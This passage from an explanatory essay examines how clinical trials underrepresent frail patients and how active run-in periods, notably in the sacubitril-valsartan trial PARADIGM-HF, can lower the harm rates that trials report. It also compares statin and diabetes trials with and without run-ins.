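Hanlon and colleagues had individual records for 125 trials with 122,069 participants, so they could check whether other illnesses explained the gap. They inferred the illnesses from the medicines people took, both in the trials and in Wales. People with more illnesses had more serious adverse events in both settings, and trial participants had fewer illnesses, so accounting for illnesses lowers the expected number of serious adverse events. In the invented COPD trial, that number might fall from 120 to 96, which would raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.75. In most of the real trials with a low ratio, the adjustment raised the ratio but left it below 1.

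A list of medicines is a crude guide to health. An inhaler shows that somebody has a lung disease but not whether they can climb the stairs. Researchers can measure health more precisely with a *frailty index*, which is the share of health problems on a long list that a person has. Someone with 8 of the 40 problems on a list scores 0.2.

Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying frailty in trials*, calculated the frailty index for participants in 19 trials. After adjustment for age, sex and the severity of the main disease, each 0.1 increase in the index (four more problems out of 40) was associated with a 46% higher rate of serious adverse events in diabetes trials, 45% in rheumatoid arthritis trials and 99% in COPD trials. Wightman, Butterly and colleagues (2025), in *Frailty in randomized controlled trials of glucose-lowering therapies for type 2 diabetes*, analysed 34 diabetes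 trials and found that the rate roughly doubled with each 0.1 increase. Excluding frail people should therefore considerably lower a trial's count of serious adverse events, regardless of the drug's effects.

Trials do include some frail patients. Between 7% and 21% of participants in the earlier set of diabetes trials scored above 0.24, which Hanlon and colleagues used as an illustrative threshold for frailty. But severely frail people were nearly absent. In 32 of the 34 trials that Wightman and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of participants scored above 0.4.

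### Diabetes trials that came close to routine care

SGLT2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. Hanlon, Wightman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of trials of Sodium-glucose Cotransporter-2 inhibitors*, compared 25 trials of these drugs with 29,544 people in Wales whose doctors had prescribed one. For each trial, they calculated the expected number of events using only the Welsh patients who met its eligibility criteria. These patients match the trial's participants much more closely than everyone with diabetes would.

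In the four large trials that tested the drugs' effects on the heart and kidneys (EMPA-REG, CANVAS, CANVAS-R and CREDENCE), participants had serious adverse events at least about as often as the Welsh patients. The same was broadly true of other trials in high-risk groups. In the rest, most of which tested whether the drugs lowered blood sugar, the rate was often between a quarter and a half of what the Welsh figures predicted. The large heart and kidney trials have the most influence on treatment guidelines, so these results are reassuring for doctors who prescribe the drugs. They also show that not all trials are unrepresentative.

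But participants in the large trials had more heart disease than the Welsh patients and fewer other illnesses, so the similar totals came from a different mix of people. Welsh doctors had also been selective. In 2015 the patients they prescribed the drugs to were 59 years old on average, eight years younger than the diabetes patients who didn't get them. By 2024 the difference was about three years. As doctors prescribe the drugs more widely, the same trials will resemble their patients less. In a reply posted under their conference abstract of the work, *Comparing age, comorbidity and event rates*, Hanlon, Wightman and colleagues noted that few participants were over 80 and suspected that the trials had still excluded many people with severe frailty.

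### Whether trials miss the drug's own harm

The ratio mainly measures how healthy the participants were, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that a trial missed 40% of the harm its drug does. In the 2022 study, Hanlon and colleagues added up the events in every group of each trial, whether people took the new drug, an older one or a placebo. Most of those events seem to have been problems that ill people ordinarily have. In the 471 trials that gave separate figures for each group, the groups rarely differed significantly, even when one took a placebo. Where they did differ, the difference was much smaller than the gap between the trials and routine care.

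Healthier participants can still make a drug's absolute harm look small. If a drug raised the rate of serious adverse events by a tenth, it would cause about 7 extra events among 1,000 people like those in the invented COPD trial, and 12 among 1,000 ordinary patients. But drugs usually cause particular kinds of harm, such as bleeding, and the overall rate of admissions is a poor guide to how much more often frail people bleed on a given drug.

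To show that a trial missed harm from the drug itself, researchers would have to compare frail people who take the drug with similar frail people who don't, preferably by randomising them. The difference in harm between the two groups would have to be bigger than it is in fitter patients. Records from routine care can also help, as they did for the kidney patients left out of RALES.

Some trials include enough moderately frail people to partly test whether drugs harm frail people more, and the results are fairly reassuring. Wightman and colleagues found no sign that frailty changed how any of the three classes of diabetes drug affected adverse events. In the 2022 study, each additional illness raised the rate of serious adverse events by about the same factor in treated and control groups. Neither result covers severely frail people, and an increase in one rare kind of event might not show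 up in a count of all serious events.

The blood-thinner trial FRAIL-AF is a more direct test. Joosten, van Doorn and colleagues (2024, *Safety of Switching from a Vitamin K Antagonist*) enrolled frail people aged 75 or over with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. All were taking a vitamin K antagonist, an older type of blood thinner. The investigators randomly assigned half to switch to one of the newer blood thinners, which guidelines generally prefer. According to the review *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, the main trials of the newer drugs had included too few frail older people.

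During follow-up of up to a year, 101 of the 662 people who switched had a major or otherwise clinically relevant bleed (15%), compared with 62 of the 661 who stayed on the older drug (9%). The hazard ratio, a form of relative risk that accounts for timing, was 1.69 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.32). The trial found no sign of fewer clots among those who switched, and the investigators stopped it early because it had little chance of showing that switching was safer.

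FRAIL-AF tested only switching from the older drug to the newer ones. Another review, *Hypertension, Atrial Fibrillation, and Orthostatic Hypotension in Older Adults*, warns against reading the trial as proof that the newer drugs are generally worse for frail people. Everyone in the trial was already established on the older drug, which probably favored that drug, as an active run-in would. Even so, doctors could not have learned about the extra bleeding from trials in fitter patients who were starting treatment.

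### Patients who qualify but never enter

He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, reviewed studies of 305 trials and found that the median trial's written eligibility criteria would have excluded 77% of patients with the condition being treated. Some of those patients have milder disease than the ones who qualify, because many trials require severe or poorly controlled disease. Industry-funded trials were no more restrictive than publicly funded ones once He and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the disease studied, which counts against a purely commercial explanation.

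The SGLT2 study suggests that the written criteria only partly explain why trial participants are healthier than other patients. Welsh patients who qualified for the blood-sugar trials had 10–20% fewer illnesses than those who did not. Trial participants generally had 40–60% fewer illnesses than the Welsh patients who qualified. Some of that second difference may arise because the trials and the Welsh health service coded illnesses differently. But participants also had far fewer serious adverse events, which suggests that they really were healthier.

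Hanlon and colleagues think that investigators are less likely to recruit people they expect to drop out or to have adverse events. This *informal exclusion* leaves little trace in a trial's published criteria. Patients also exclude themselves when they feel unable to attend frequent clinic visits. Some investigators write their discretion into the criteria. *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?*, a study of trial registrations, reports that 22% of the cancer trials let staff exclude people at their own discretion.

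There are decent reasons for leaving frail people out of trials. An unexpected side effect could do them more harm, and a long day of tests is a burden. Frail people also leave trials more often. In the diabetes trials, each extra 0.1 on the frailty index raised the odds of not finishing by 41%, and every early departure makes the results harder to interpret. Frail people also have many hospital admissions and deaths unrelated to the drug, which can obscure a harm that it causes only rarely. Sheppard, Lown and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Generalizability of Blood Pressure Lowering Trials to Older Patients* that up to two-thirds of people over 80 would not have qualified for earlier blood-pressure trials, but they accept that nobody can run a trial in every population.

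The ethical argument for excluding frail people from a trial is strongest when doctors will not give them the drug after the trial either. Otherwise, exclusion only postpones their exposure, and they then take the drug with less monitoring and no control group.

### What regulators ask for

The European Medicines Agency still lists the 1993 ICH guideline on older patients as current on its page *ICH E7 Studies in support of special populations*. The *E7 Guideline* calls for participants who are "reasonably representative" of the people who will later take the drug. For diseases that affect both younger and older people, it suggests a minimum of 100 older patients, which is enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones.

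The ICH raised its expectations in a set of answers that the European Medicines Agency published as *Studies in Support of Special Populations* (2010). It said that companies should usually include more than 100 older patients across the whole age range, report results for bands such as 65–74 and 75–84, and write eligibility criteria that let in people with other illnesses and medicines. The ICH acknowledged a reluctance to include frail patients, but pointed out that randomisation should allow investigators to tell the drug's effects from other causes. It added that a company that cannot recruit enough older patients should plan to collect the data once the drug is on sale, and that the label should mention any gaps.

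None of this sets a quota for frail people, and the FDA labels its version of the answers nonbinding. *Inclusion of functional measures and frailty*, a paper on how regulators assess medicines for older adults, describes more than a decade of efforts to include older people in trials, "with little success".

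## Sacubitril-valsartan: two run-ins on active drugs before randomisation

Unlike eligibility criteria and doctors' discretion, an active run-in removes people from a trial after they have taken the drug. PARADIGM-HF, the trial that led to approval of the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan (sold as Entresto), had two consecutive active run-ins. About a fifth of the people who started them were never randomised, and the trial's main comparison of harms leaves those people out.

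Valsartan blocks angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and makes the body hold on to salt. Sacubitril blocks neprilysin, an enzyme that breaks down hormones with the opposite effects. Novartis, the manufacturer, compared the combination with enalapril, an ACE inhibitor that doctors had long used for heart failure. Both treatments ease the heart's work by lowering blood pressure, but both can lower it too far, impair the kidneys or raise potassium.

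### From 18,071 candidates to 8,442 patients

McDowell and Smith (2015) report in the FDA's *Clinical Review* that candidates had to have taken an ACE inhibitor, or a drug like valsartan, at a moderate dose for at least four weeks, so nobody in the trial was new to this kind of treatment. The investigators excluded people who had not tolerated the recommended doses in the past, and those with very weak kidneys, high potassium or low blood pressure. Of the 18,071 people screened, they excluded 1,436 for high potassium and 4,661 for having too little of a hormone that the heart releases under strain, which usually means milder disease.

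The 10,521 people who entered the run-ins stopped their old drug and took enalapril, either starting at 10 mg twice a day or building up to it. After a gap of about 36 hours, they moved to sacubitril-valsartan, at half the target dose for one or two weeks and then at the full dose for two to four weeks. They did not know which drug they were taking. *"Real World" Eligibility for Sacubitril/Valsartan in Unselected Heart Failure Patients*, a Swedish registry study, notes that patients needed satisfactory kidney function and potassium at each step, and no symptoms of low blood pressure.

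During the enalapril phase, 1,102 people left, and 977 of the remaining 9,419 left during the sacubitril-valsartan phase. The investigators randomised the other 8,442. (The FDA counts 982 failures in the second phase, mainly because the investigators randomised six of them by mistake.) Just over half of those who left did so because of an adverse event. These were 591 people, or 5.6% of those on enalapril, and 551 people, or 5.9% of those on sacubitril-valsartan. The others withdrew consent, broke the trial's rules, died or left for less common reasons.

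People with weak kidneys were more likely to leave. At screening, 35% of the patients who were later randomised had at least moderately reduced kidney function, compared with 49% of those who left while taking enalapril and 45% of those who left while taking sacubitril-valsartan. *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure*, a review, reports that people with lower blood pressure and more severe heart failure were also more likely to drop out. The randomised patients' blood pressure averaged 128 or 129 at screening, compared with about 125 for the dropouts. One of McDowell and Smith's tables seems to show the opposite because it gives the randomised patients an average of 121, but that figure appears to come from the day of randomisation, after weeks of treatment.

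### Six weeks of run-in and two years of treatment

The run-ins typically lasted about six weeks in total, and 1,142 people stopped during them because of an adverse event. After randomisation, patients took their assigned drug for a median of two years, and another 966 stopped for the same reason. They were 450 of the 4,203 people on sacubitril-valsartan (10.7%) and 516 of the 4,229 on enalapril (12.2%). These percentages therefore leave out more than half of the people who stopped a trial drug because of an adverse event.

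McDowell and Smith also give the rates of the drugs' most typical harms per 100 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person treated for a year.

| Events per 100 patient-years | Enalapril, run-in | Enalapril, after randomisation | Sacubitril-valsartan, run-in | Sacubitril-valsartan, after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 59.3 | 9.5 | 61.1 | 13.2 |
| Kidney trouble | 50.6 | 8.8 | 35.4 | 7.9 |
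| High potassium | 50.8 | 7.1 | 32.3 | 5.7 |

All of these harms were at least four times as frequent in the run-ins. The removal of susceptible people probably doesn't explain the whole drop. These side effects tend to appear soon after a patient starts a drug or moves to a higher dose, so the rate would probably have fallen even if everyone had stayed.

The trial also had stricter stopping rules during the run-ins than after randomisation. A potassium level of 5.5 mmol/L was enough to remove someone before randomisation, but afterwards investigators had to stop the drug only at 6.0. After randomisation they could also lower the dose, and about 42% of patients in each group had at least one reduction. Candidates who could not take the full dose of sacubitril-valsartan during the run-in had to leave, though in ordinary practice some would have continued on a lower dose.

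Even so, the dropouts make a large difference to how tolerable the drug looks. A rough way to include them is to count from the first dose of sacubitril-valsartan. 90% of the people who took that dose were randomised, so the estimate is the share who stopped during the run-in plus 90% of the rate after randomisation. The counts below come from the trial's adverse-event forms, which give a lower run-in total (532) than the forms investigators filled in at the end of the run-in (551).

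| Reason for stopping sacubitril-valsartan | In the run-in (9,419 people) | After randomisation (4,203 people) | Estimate from the first dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 532 (5.6%) | 450 (10.7%) | 15% |
| Low blood pressure | 171 (1.8%) | 36 (0.9%) | 2.6% |
| Kidney trouble | 154 (1.6%) | 29 (0.7%) | 2.3% |
| High potassium | 108 (1.1%) | 11 (0.3%) | 1.4% |

For all adverse events combined, the estimate is about 1.4 times the rate after randomisation, but for the three harms most typical of the drug it is at least three times the rate. Most of the adverse events that made people stop later in the trial were probably problems common in people with heart failure, which a month's run-in does little to screen out. The estimate is still too low for people new to this kind of treatment, because everyone it covers had already tolerated enalapril.

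### No control group in the run-ins

The run-ins had no placebo group, so they don't show how many of the events the drugs caused. Heart failure itself lowers blood pressure and damages the kidneys, and most candidates took several other medicines that do the same. Potassium also varies from one blood test to the next, so some people will cross a fixed limit by chance.

During the run-ins, 55 people died in the enalapril phase and 63 in the sacubitril-valsartan phase. The FDA's event rates imply about 570 patient-years of treatment in the first phase and 800 in the second, so the death rates were roughly 10 and 8 per 100 patient-years. The rates after randomisation were similar, at about 9 on enalapril and 8 on sacubitril-valsartan. The run-in deaths therefore look like the deaths normally expected in heart failure, although without a control group, a modest effect in either direction can't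 be ruled out.

The evidence that the drugs were responsible is stronger for low blood pressure, kidney trouble and high potassium, because both treatments are known to cause them and because they were much more common in the first weeks. It still does not show how many of the people who stopped would have been fine on placebo.

### Why the order and length of the run-ins matter

Similar shares of people left during the two run-ins, 10.5% on enalapril and 10.4% on sacubitril-valsartan, but the run-ins differed in two ways that distort the comparison. Everyone took enalapril first, and the drugs share several side effects, so many of the people most prone to them had already left when the second phase began. That would have made sacubitril-valsartan look better tolerated. The second phase also lasted about twice as long (a median of 29 days compared with 15), which gave sacubitril-valsartan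 more time to cause side effects. These distortions work in opposite directions, and we cannot separate them using the trial's data.

Rates of low blood pressure give some idea of what the order of the run-ins may have hidden. During the run-ins, low blood pressure was almost equally common on both drugs. After randomisation, it was about 40% more common on sacubitril-valsartan (hazard ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). The randomised comparison is much more trustworthy, because chance decided who took which drug.

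Everyone in that comparison had just spent about a month on sacubitril-valsartan, including at least two weeks at the full dose. Those assigned to it stayed on it, while those assigned to enalapril went back to a drug they had taken for about two weeks. A critic could reasonably say that the longer run-in removed more of the people who react badly to sacubitril-valsartan, and so favoured the new drug.

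However, 78% of the randomised patients had been on an ACE inhibitor before the trial, and the trial excluded anyone known not to tolerate the recommended doses. People who react badly to drugs like enalapril had therefore had months or years to drop out, much like people who react badly to the older blood thinner in FRAIL-AF. It isn't clear which drug benefited more from this screening. The absolute harm rates reported for both drugs are probably lower than the rates among patients just starting treatment.

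### Swelling of the face and throat

The FDA worried most about *angioedema*, a sudden swelling under the skin that can close the airway. Omapatrilat, an earlier drug that acted as both an ACE inhibitor and a neprilysin blocker, was never approved in the United States. In a trial of 25,302 people with high blood pressure, 274 on omapatrilat had angioedema, compared with 86 on enalapril. McDowell and Smith note that 88 of the omapatrilat cases came on the first day of treatment, compared with 3 on enalapril. A trial that began counting cases after a month on the drug would have missed those first-day cases.

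In PARADIGM-HF, an independent committee confirmed 15 cases of angioedema during the enalapril run-in and 10 during the sacubitril-valsartan run-in. Of these 25 people, 23 left before randomisation. After randomisation there were 19 cases on sacubitril-valsartan (0.5%) and 10 on enalapril (0.2%), a relative risk of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.5). None of the cases in either phase blocked the airway. The run-in figures suggest that sacubitril-valsartan is far safer than omapatrilat in the first days, since only one person had angioedema within a day of starting it. But the trial had already excluded anyone with a history of angioedema, and everyone who started sacubitril-valsartan in the run-in had just tolerated enalapril.

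The figures for Black patients are less reassuring. Five of the 213 who took sacubitril-valsartan after randomisation had angioedema (2.4%), compared with one of the 214 on enalapril. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower than 2.4%. The run-in had also removed two other Black patients who had angioedema on enalapril. In 2009 the FDA told Novartis to include at least 300 African Americans because of their higher risk of angioedema. The trial randomised 428 Black patients worldwide, but only about 110 of them were in the United States.

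### How the FDA handled the run-ins

FDA reviewers McDowell and Smith wrote that the results after randomisation "may underestimate the true risk" of the drug, because the run-ins had left a highly selected group of patients. Norman Stockbridge, the director of the division that handled the application, called the run-ins "a feature that complicates description of study results" in his *Divisional Memo* (2015). They all still recommended approval because they thought the drug's benefit outweighed its risks, and that doctors could manage the risks by monitoring patients and adjusting the dose.

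The FDA's 2015 label for the drug describes both run-ins in unusual detail, giving their length, the share of people who left each one and the main adverse events that made them stop. It then warns that, because of this design, the rates it lists are "lower than expected in practice". The agency's later guidance on enrichment recommends this kind of disclosure, and doctors can learn much more from it than from the RALES abstract, which described hyperkalaemia as "minimal".

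The warning is in the label's section on adverse reactions. The earlier section on precautions gives the rates of low blood pressure (18% on sacubitril-valsartan and 12% on enalapril) without the warning, though it refers readers to the later section. The label also doesn't estimate how much lower the rates are, so a doctor could reasonably take "lower" to mean slightly lower or several times lower. The agency could hardly have given an exact figure, because the run-ins had no control group.

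The label also covers people whom the trial excluded. The FDA recommended half the usual starting dose for patients who were taking no ACE inhibitor or similar drug, or only a low dose of one (Thompson, 2015, *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review*). The evidence came partly from a 12-week study in which more of these patients reached the full dose and stayed on it when doctors raised the dose gradually. That study also had a five-day run-in on sacubitril-valsartan. People with severe kidney disease, whom PARADIGM-HF had excluded, are exposed to about 2.7 times as much of sacubitril's active form, so the FDA recommended the same low starting dose for them.

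### The dose of enalapril

The FDA was also worried about the comparator. Novartis proposed a target of 10 mg of enalapril twice a day, as in an earlier trial that had shown a survival benefit. According to Thompson, the agency objected in 2009 that this was inadequate, since the instructions on enalapril's label were to raise the dose further, up to a maximum of 20 mg twice a day. The valsartan in the new drug matched the full recommended dose for heart failure. The disagreement was one reason the FDA declined to endorse the trial's design in advance, but Novartis went ahead with 10 mg.

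McDowell and Smith later judged the enalapril dose reasonable. In an older trial with a target of 20 mg twice a day, only 22% of patients reached it, but those patients were much sicker than most people in PARADIGM-HF. A higher target might have made enalapril work better, or it might just have made more people stop taking it. The reviewers could not tell which, so they opposed letting Novartis claim superiority to enalapril in the drug's official indication.

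If 10 mg of enalapril was too low a dose, it would have prevented fewer deaths than a higher dose, making sacubitril-valsartan look more effective than it is. But it would also have caused fewer side effects, making sacubitril-valsartan look more harmful by comparison. This could explain part of the excess of low blood pressure on sacubitril-valsartan. So the enalapril dose, unlike the run-ins, gives no reason to think that the trial hid harm.

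### The case for the run-ins

Desai, Solomon and colleagues (2016) write in *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* that the run-ins were meant to ensure that patients could tolerate both drugs in the short term. This is a sensible aim in a trial that follows people for years. Patients who stop their assigned drug a week after randomisation still count in its group, which obscures the difference between the groups. A run-in also somewhat resembles good medical practice. A doctor whose patient feels faint on a new drug will lower the dose or stop it, and only patients who continue can benefit in the long run.

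The benefit was large. Over a median of 27 months, 21.8% of the sacubitril-valsartan group died of heart or blood-vessel disease or were hospitalised for heart failure, compared with 26.5% of the enalapril group (hazard ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87). Deaths from any cause were also lower, at 17.0% compared with 19.8%.

To test whether the run-ins had inflated this benefit, Desai and colleagues gave more weight to the randomised patients who most resembled the dropouts, such as those with weak kidneys. The hazard ratio was still 0.80. When they assumed instead that the dropouts would have gained nothing from the new drug, it rose only to 0.84.

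A rough calculation shows why the benefit remains when the people who dropped out during the run-ins are included. Four-fifths of those who entered the run-ins were randomised, and their hazard ratio was 0.80. If the drug had no effect in the other fifth, a ratio of 1.0, the average would be 0.84. To cancel the benefit, the drug would have had to raise the dropouts' risk of death or hospital admission by about 80%. That is hard to believe, particularly because many of them left for reasons unrelated to side effects and the rest would have stopped taking the drug.

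Reweighting works less well for harm. It can make the randomised patients resemble the dropouts in age, kidney function and anything else that investigators recorded at the start. But a patient with weak kidneys who completed the run-in was able to tolerate the drug, while a dropout with equally weak kidneys may not have been, and giving the first patient more weight doesn't reveal what happened to the second. The analysis is therefore a good defence of the drug's benefit, but it leaves open how often people who start the drug will be harmed by it.

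Other evidence suggests that the missing harm was mostly mild. In the sacubitril-valsartan run-in, 485 people had an adverse event related to low blood pressure, which was serious in 25. Of 260 cases of high potassium, 6 were serious. *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure* also reports that patients who had low blood pressure during the run-ins but still reached randomisation benefited about as much as other randomised patients. Because these patients had reacted to a drug, they are a better guide to the dropouts than patients who merely had similar kidney function, though their reactions were presumably milder than the dropouts'.

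The same review describes PIONEER-HF, a later trial that compared the two drugs in people hospitalised with worsening heart failure and had no run-in on either drug. Low blood pressure with symptoms was not significantly more common on sacubitril-valsartan. In PARADIGM-HF, it had affected 14.0% of patients on sacubitril-valsartan after randomisation and 9.2% on enalapril. This is mildly reassuring about how the drugs compare, although patients in PIONEER-HF had to be stable, with a systolic blood pressure of at least 100. Finding out whether run-ins lower the harm found in trials more generally would take studies that compare many trials with and without them.

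### Sicker patients

How far the trial's harm rates apply in practice also depends on who gets the drug. *Characteristics and Treatments of Patients Enrolled in the CHAMP-HF Registry* compared the trial's randomised patients with American outpatients who had the same kind of heart failure, and found them broadly similar. A standard risk score put their chance of dying within a year at about 10% in the trial and 12% in the registry. This suggests that PARADIGM-HF's patients were not unusually healthy. But similarities in age, blood pressure and risk of death don't show that the registry patients would tolerate the drug as well as the trial's patients, who were randomised only after tolerating it during the run-in.

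Patients who have recently been in hospital are less like the trial's participants. The registry paper cites a study of 210 people treated for heart failure at the Cleveland Clinic. At a check-up within a month of leaving hospital, 71% qualified for sacubitril-valsartan under the FDA's label, but only 26% would have qualified for the trial.

Run-ins in other trials of the drug also removed many people. In PARAGON-HF, which enrolled people whose hearts still contracted fairly normally, 16.1% dropped out before randomisation. In the LIFE trial, which enrolled people with advanced heart failure, 18% could not tolerate sacubitril-valsartan during the run-in. That is about three times the share who stopped it because of an adverse event in PARADIGM-HF's run-in, though the trials may not have defined intolerance the same way. The 2015 label covers patients with the most severe class of symptoms,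 but only 60 of the 8,442 people randomised in PARADIGM-HF were in that class.

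## Statins, diabetes drugs and heart drugs: trials with and without run-ins

PARADIGM-HF lost about a fifth of its candidates during two active run-ins, but one trial can't show what its harm rates would have been without them. So researchers have compared trials that had run-ins with trials of similar drugs that didn't, and mostly found little difference in harm. But many of the run-ins they studied used a placebo, which can't reveal who reacts badly to a drug.

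### Muscle pain in the Heart Protection Study

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes, but some people who take them complain of muscle pain. The Heart Protection Study tested one statin, simvastatin, in British patients who mostly had vascular disease or diabetes. Armitage, Bowman and colleagues (2009) report in *Effects of simvastatin 40 mg daily on muscle and liver adverse effects* that 32,145 people entered the trial's run-in, with four weeks on placebo and then four to six weeks on simvastatin. The investigators randomised 20,536 of them, after the other 36% had left. People who had a side effect during the run-in, or believed they had one, were not supposed to continue to randomisation.

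Among the people who continued after the run-in, simvastatin seemed to have almost no effect on muscles. At each visit, about 6% of both the simvastatin and placebo groups reported unexplained muscle pain or weakness, and over five years a third of each group did so at least once. Sixty people on simvastatin and 62 on placebo stopped their tablets because of muscle symptoms. Ten people on simvastatin and four on placebo developed myopathy, defined in the trial as muscle symptoms with a more than tenfold rise in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle.

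Armitage and colleagues raise the objection that people whose muscles react to simvastatin had left before randomisation. At the randomisation visit, 531 candidates (2.2% of those who attended) reported new unexplained muscle symptoms and were not randomised. Armitage and colleagues argue that losing them can't have mattered much, because muscle symptoms were equally common in both groups afterwards.

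This answer is partly circular. If the run-in had removed everyone whose muscles react to simvastatin, the remaining people would also have had equal rates on the drug and on placebo. The background rate is a better argument. About 6% of people reported symptoms at visits that were usually four to six months apart, so 2.2% over a run-in of eight to ten weeks is roughly the rate to expect if the drug had no effect.

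The earlier dropouts suggest the same thing. Of those who cancelled their appointment because of a minor adverse event, 193 did so during the placebo phase and 217 during the simvastatin phase. Even that small difference may be spurious, because the investigators recorded when people reported a problem, not when it began. But another 3,129 people, almost six times as many as had known muscle symptoms, never came to their appointment and gave no reason. Some of them may have been in pain.

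Myopathy may have been more frequent during the run-in than after randomisation. Two people developed it during the simvastatin phase, which at most 29,000 people entered for about five weeks each. That is about 0.7 cases per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 0.2 after randomisation. Two cases are far too few to be sure of the difference, and one of the two patients had kidney disease that should have ruled them out of the trial. *Independent risk factors for simvastatin-related myopathy*, a later analysis of three large simvastatin trials, left out seven further cases from before randomisation because the investigators lacked comparable data on those patients' risk factors.

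### What the pooled statin trials can settle

Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022) gave the fullest reply to the critics in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*. They obtained individual records from 19 blinded trials comparing a statin with placebo in 123,940 people. Over about four years, 27.1% of people on a statin and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness. Nearly all the excess came in the first year, when the rate was 7% higher on a statin (95% confidence interval 4% to 10%), or about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people. The statin therefore caused only about one in 15 of the first-year reports among people who took one.

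Reith and colleagues also sorted the trials by whether they had an active run-in, a placebo run-in or none. The relative increase in the first year did not seem to differ between these groups, and they conclude that run-ins had not led researchers to underestimate the risk. They made this comparison after the fact, and they leave the details to an appendix. Their results section includes neither the number of trials with an active run-in nor separate figures for those trials. The Heart Protection Study, which had an active run-in, supplied a sixth of the participants in the 19 trials.

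The excess is so small that the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Suppose trials with active run-ins supplied a third of the evidence, and statins truly raised muscle complaints by 4% in those trials and by 10% in the others. A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that this difference would fall just short of statistical significance, so an active run-in could hide more than half of the excess unnoticed.

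Even so, the hidden harm would be modest. If the true first-year increase were 14%, twice the pooled estimate, about seven in eight muscle complaints on a statin would still have another cause. Reith and colleagues cite earlier reviews that attribute most of these complaints to the nocebo effect, in which people feel a side effect because they expect one. The defenders of the statin trials seem to have the stronger argument on muscle pain, but it rests more on the small excess across all 19 trials than on the comparison of run-ins.

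The share of people who reported muscle symptoms in the first year also ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, depending on how actively the investigators asked. With that much variation between trials, a run-in would have to change the absolute rate enormously for its effect to be noticeable.

### Four diabetes drugs

DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of drugs for type 2 diabetes, allow a more direct comparison because companies tested them both with and without run-ins. Fralick, Avorn and colleagues (2018), in *Application and impact of run-in studies*, reviewed 258 medicines approved in the United States between 2006 and 2014 and found that fewer than 5% had both kinds of trial. They pooled 106 trials of four DPP-4 inhibitors, 88 with a run-in and 18 without.

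The results were very similar. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell by 0.70 percentage points in trials with run-ins and by 0.76 in trials without. The reported rate of serious adverse events was, if anything, slightly higher in trials with run-ins, at 4% of patients (95% confidence interval 3% to 5%) compared with 3% (1% to 4%) in trials without.

These are absolute rates, and the two sets of trials differed in other ways that affect them. The run-in trials measured their main result after 27 weeks on average, compared with 20 weeks in the others. A trial that lasts a third longer should record about a third more events, which would account for the whole difference between 3% and 4%. Nearly all the run-in trials were double-blind, compared with a third of the rest, and the run-in trials were more likely to report serious adverse events at all.

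A bigger limitation is that few of the run-ins gave people a DPP-4 inhibitor. About three-quarters used placebo, and only 15 of the 88 used a drug, usually metformin, an older diabetes treatment. Very few candidates can have left because they reacted badly to a DPP-4 inhibitor, so this comparison had little chance of showing that such departures lower the harm rate. Fralick and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to trials like PARADIGM-HF.

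### Matched heart trials: relative risks and absolute rates

Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, made a larger comparison, of 66 trials with run-ins and 111 without. All tested drugs that prevent heart disease and strokes by lowering blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Murphy and colleagues matched each run-in trial with trials of the same class of drug in similar patients, then divided its relative risk by that of its matches to get a ratio of relative risks. If run-ins hide a drug's harm, the ratio for harm should be below 1.

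The ratio for stopping the medicine because of an adverse event was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.29. (The abstract gives the upper limit as 1.21, but the 1.29 in the results table is almost certainly right, because the two limits should differ from the estimate by about the same factor.) Murphy and colleagues take this as evidence that run-ins are unlikely to bias the relative risk of harm.

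Their interval is too wide to give much confidence about that. In the trials without run-ins, people on the drug were 19% more likely than the control group to stop because of an adverse event. At the low end of the interval, run-ins would multiply that relative risk by 0.85, lowering it from 1.19 to 1.01 and hiding nearly all the harm. At the high end, they would raise it to about 1.5. The estimate also depends on the method. When Murphy and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, trial size and other differences instead of matching the trials, the ratio was 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07).

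Even a ratio precisely estimated at 1 would not rule out a difference in absolute rates. A run-in can remove people who are prone to stop taking any tablet, including a placebo, which lowers the rate of stopping in both groups but leaves the relative risk unchanged. Murphy and colleagues' figures for the control groups show how much this could matter. The last two rows of the table are estimates, calculated by applying each relative risk to the control rate.

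| Stopping because of an adverse event, per 1,000 patient-years | Trials with run-ins | Trials without run-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the control groups | 12.8 | 34.9 |
| Relative risk on the drug | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Estimated rate on the drug | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Estimated extra cases due to the drug | 2.8 | 6.6 |

On these figures, the relative risks are almost identical in trials with and without run-ins, but the drugs appear to cause fewer than half as many extra cases in the run-in trials. A doctor who used the absolute rate from a run-in trial could tell patients that about 16 in 1,000 people stop the drug each year because of side effects, when the rate without a run-in might be over 40 in 1,000.

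But the difference between the control groups could be due to chance. Murphy and colleagues estimated 9.5 fewer cases per 1,000 patient-years in the run-in trials, with an interval from 28 fewer to 9 more. This difference is smaller than the one in the table, presumably because they weighted the trials differently. They say their analysis may have been too small to detect a real difference in these rates. The data are compatible both with run-ins having no effect on absolute harm and with run-ins cutting it by more than half.

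Of the 66 trials, 42 had only a placebo run-in, 14 had only an active one, 9 had both, and 1 had a run-in of unclear type. Because most had only a placebo run-in, averaging across all the trials would dilute any effect confined to active run-ins.

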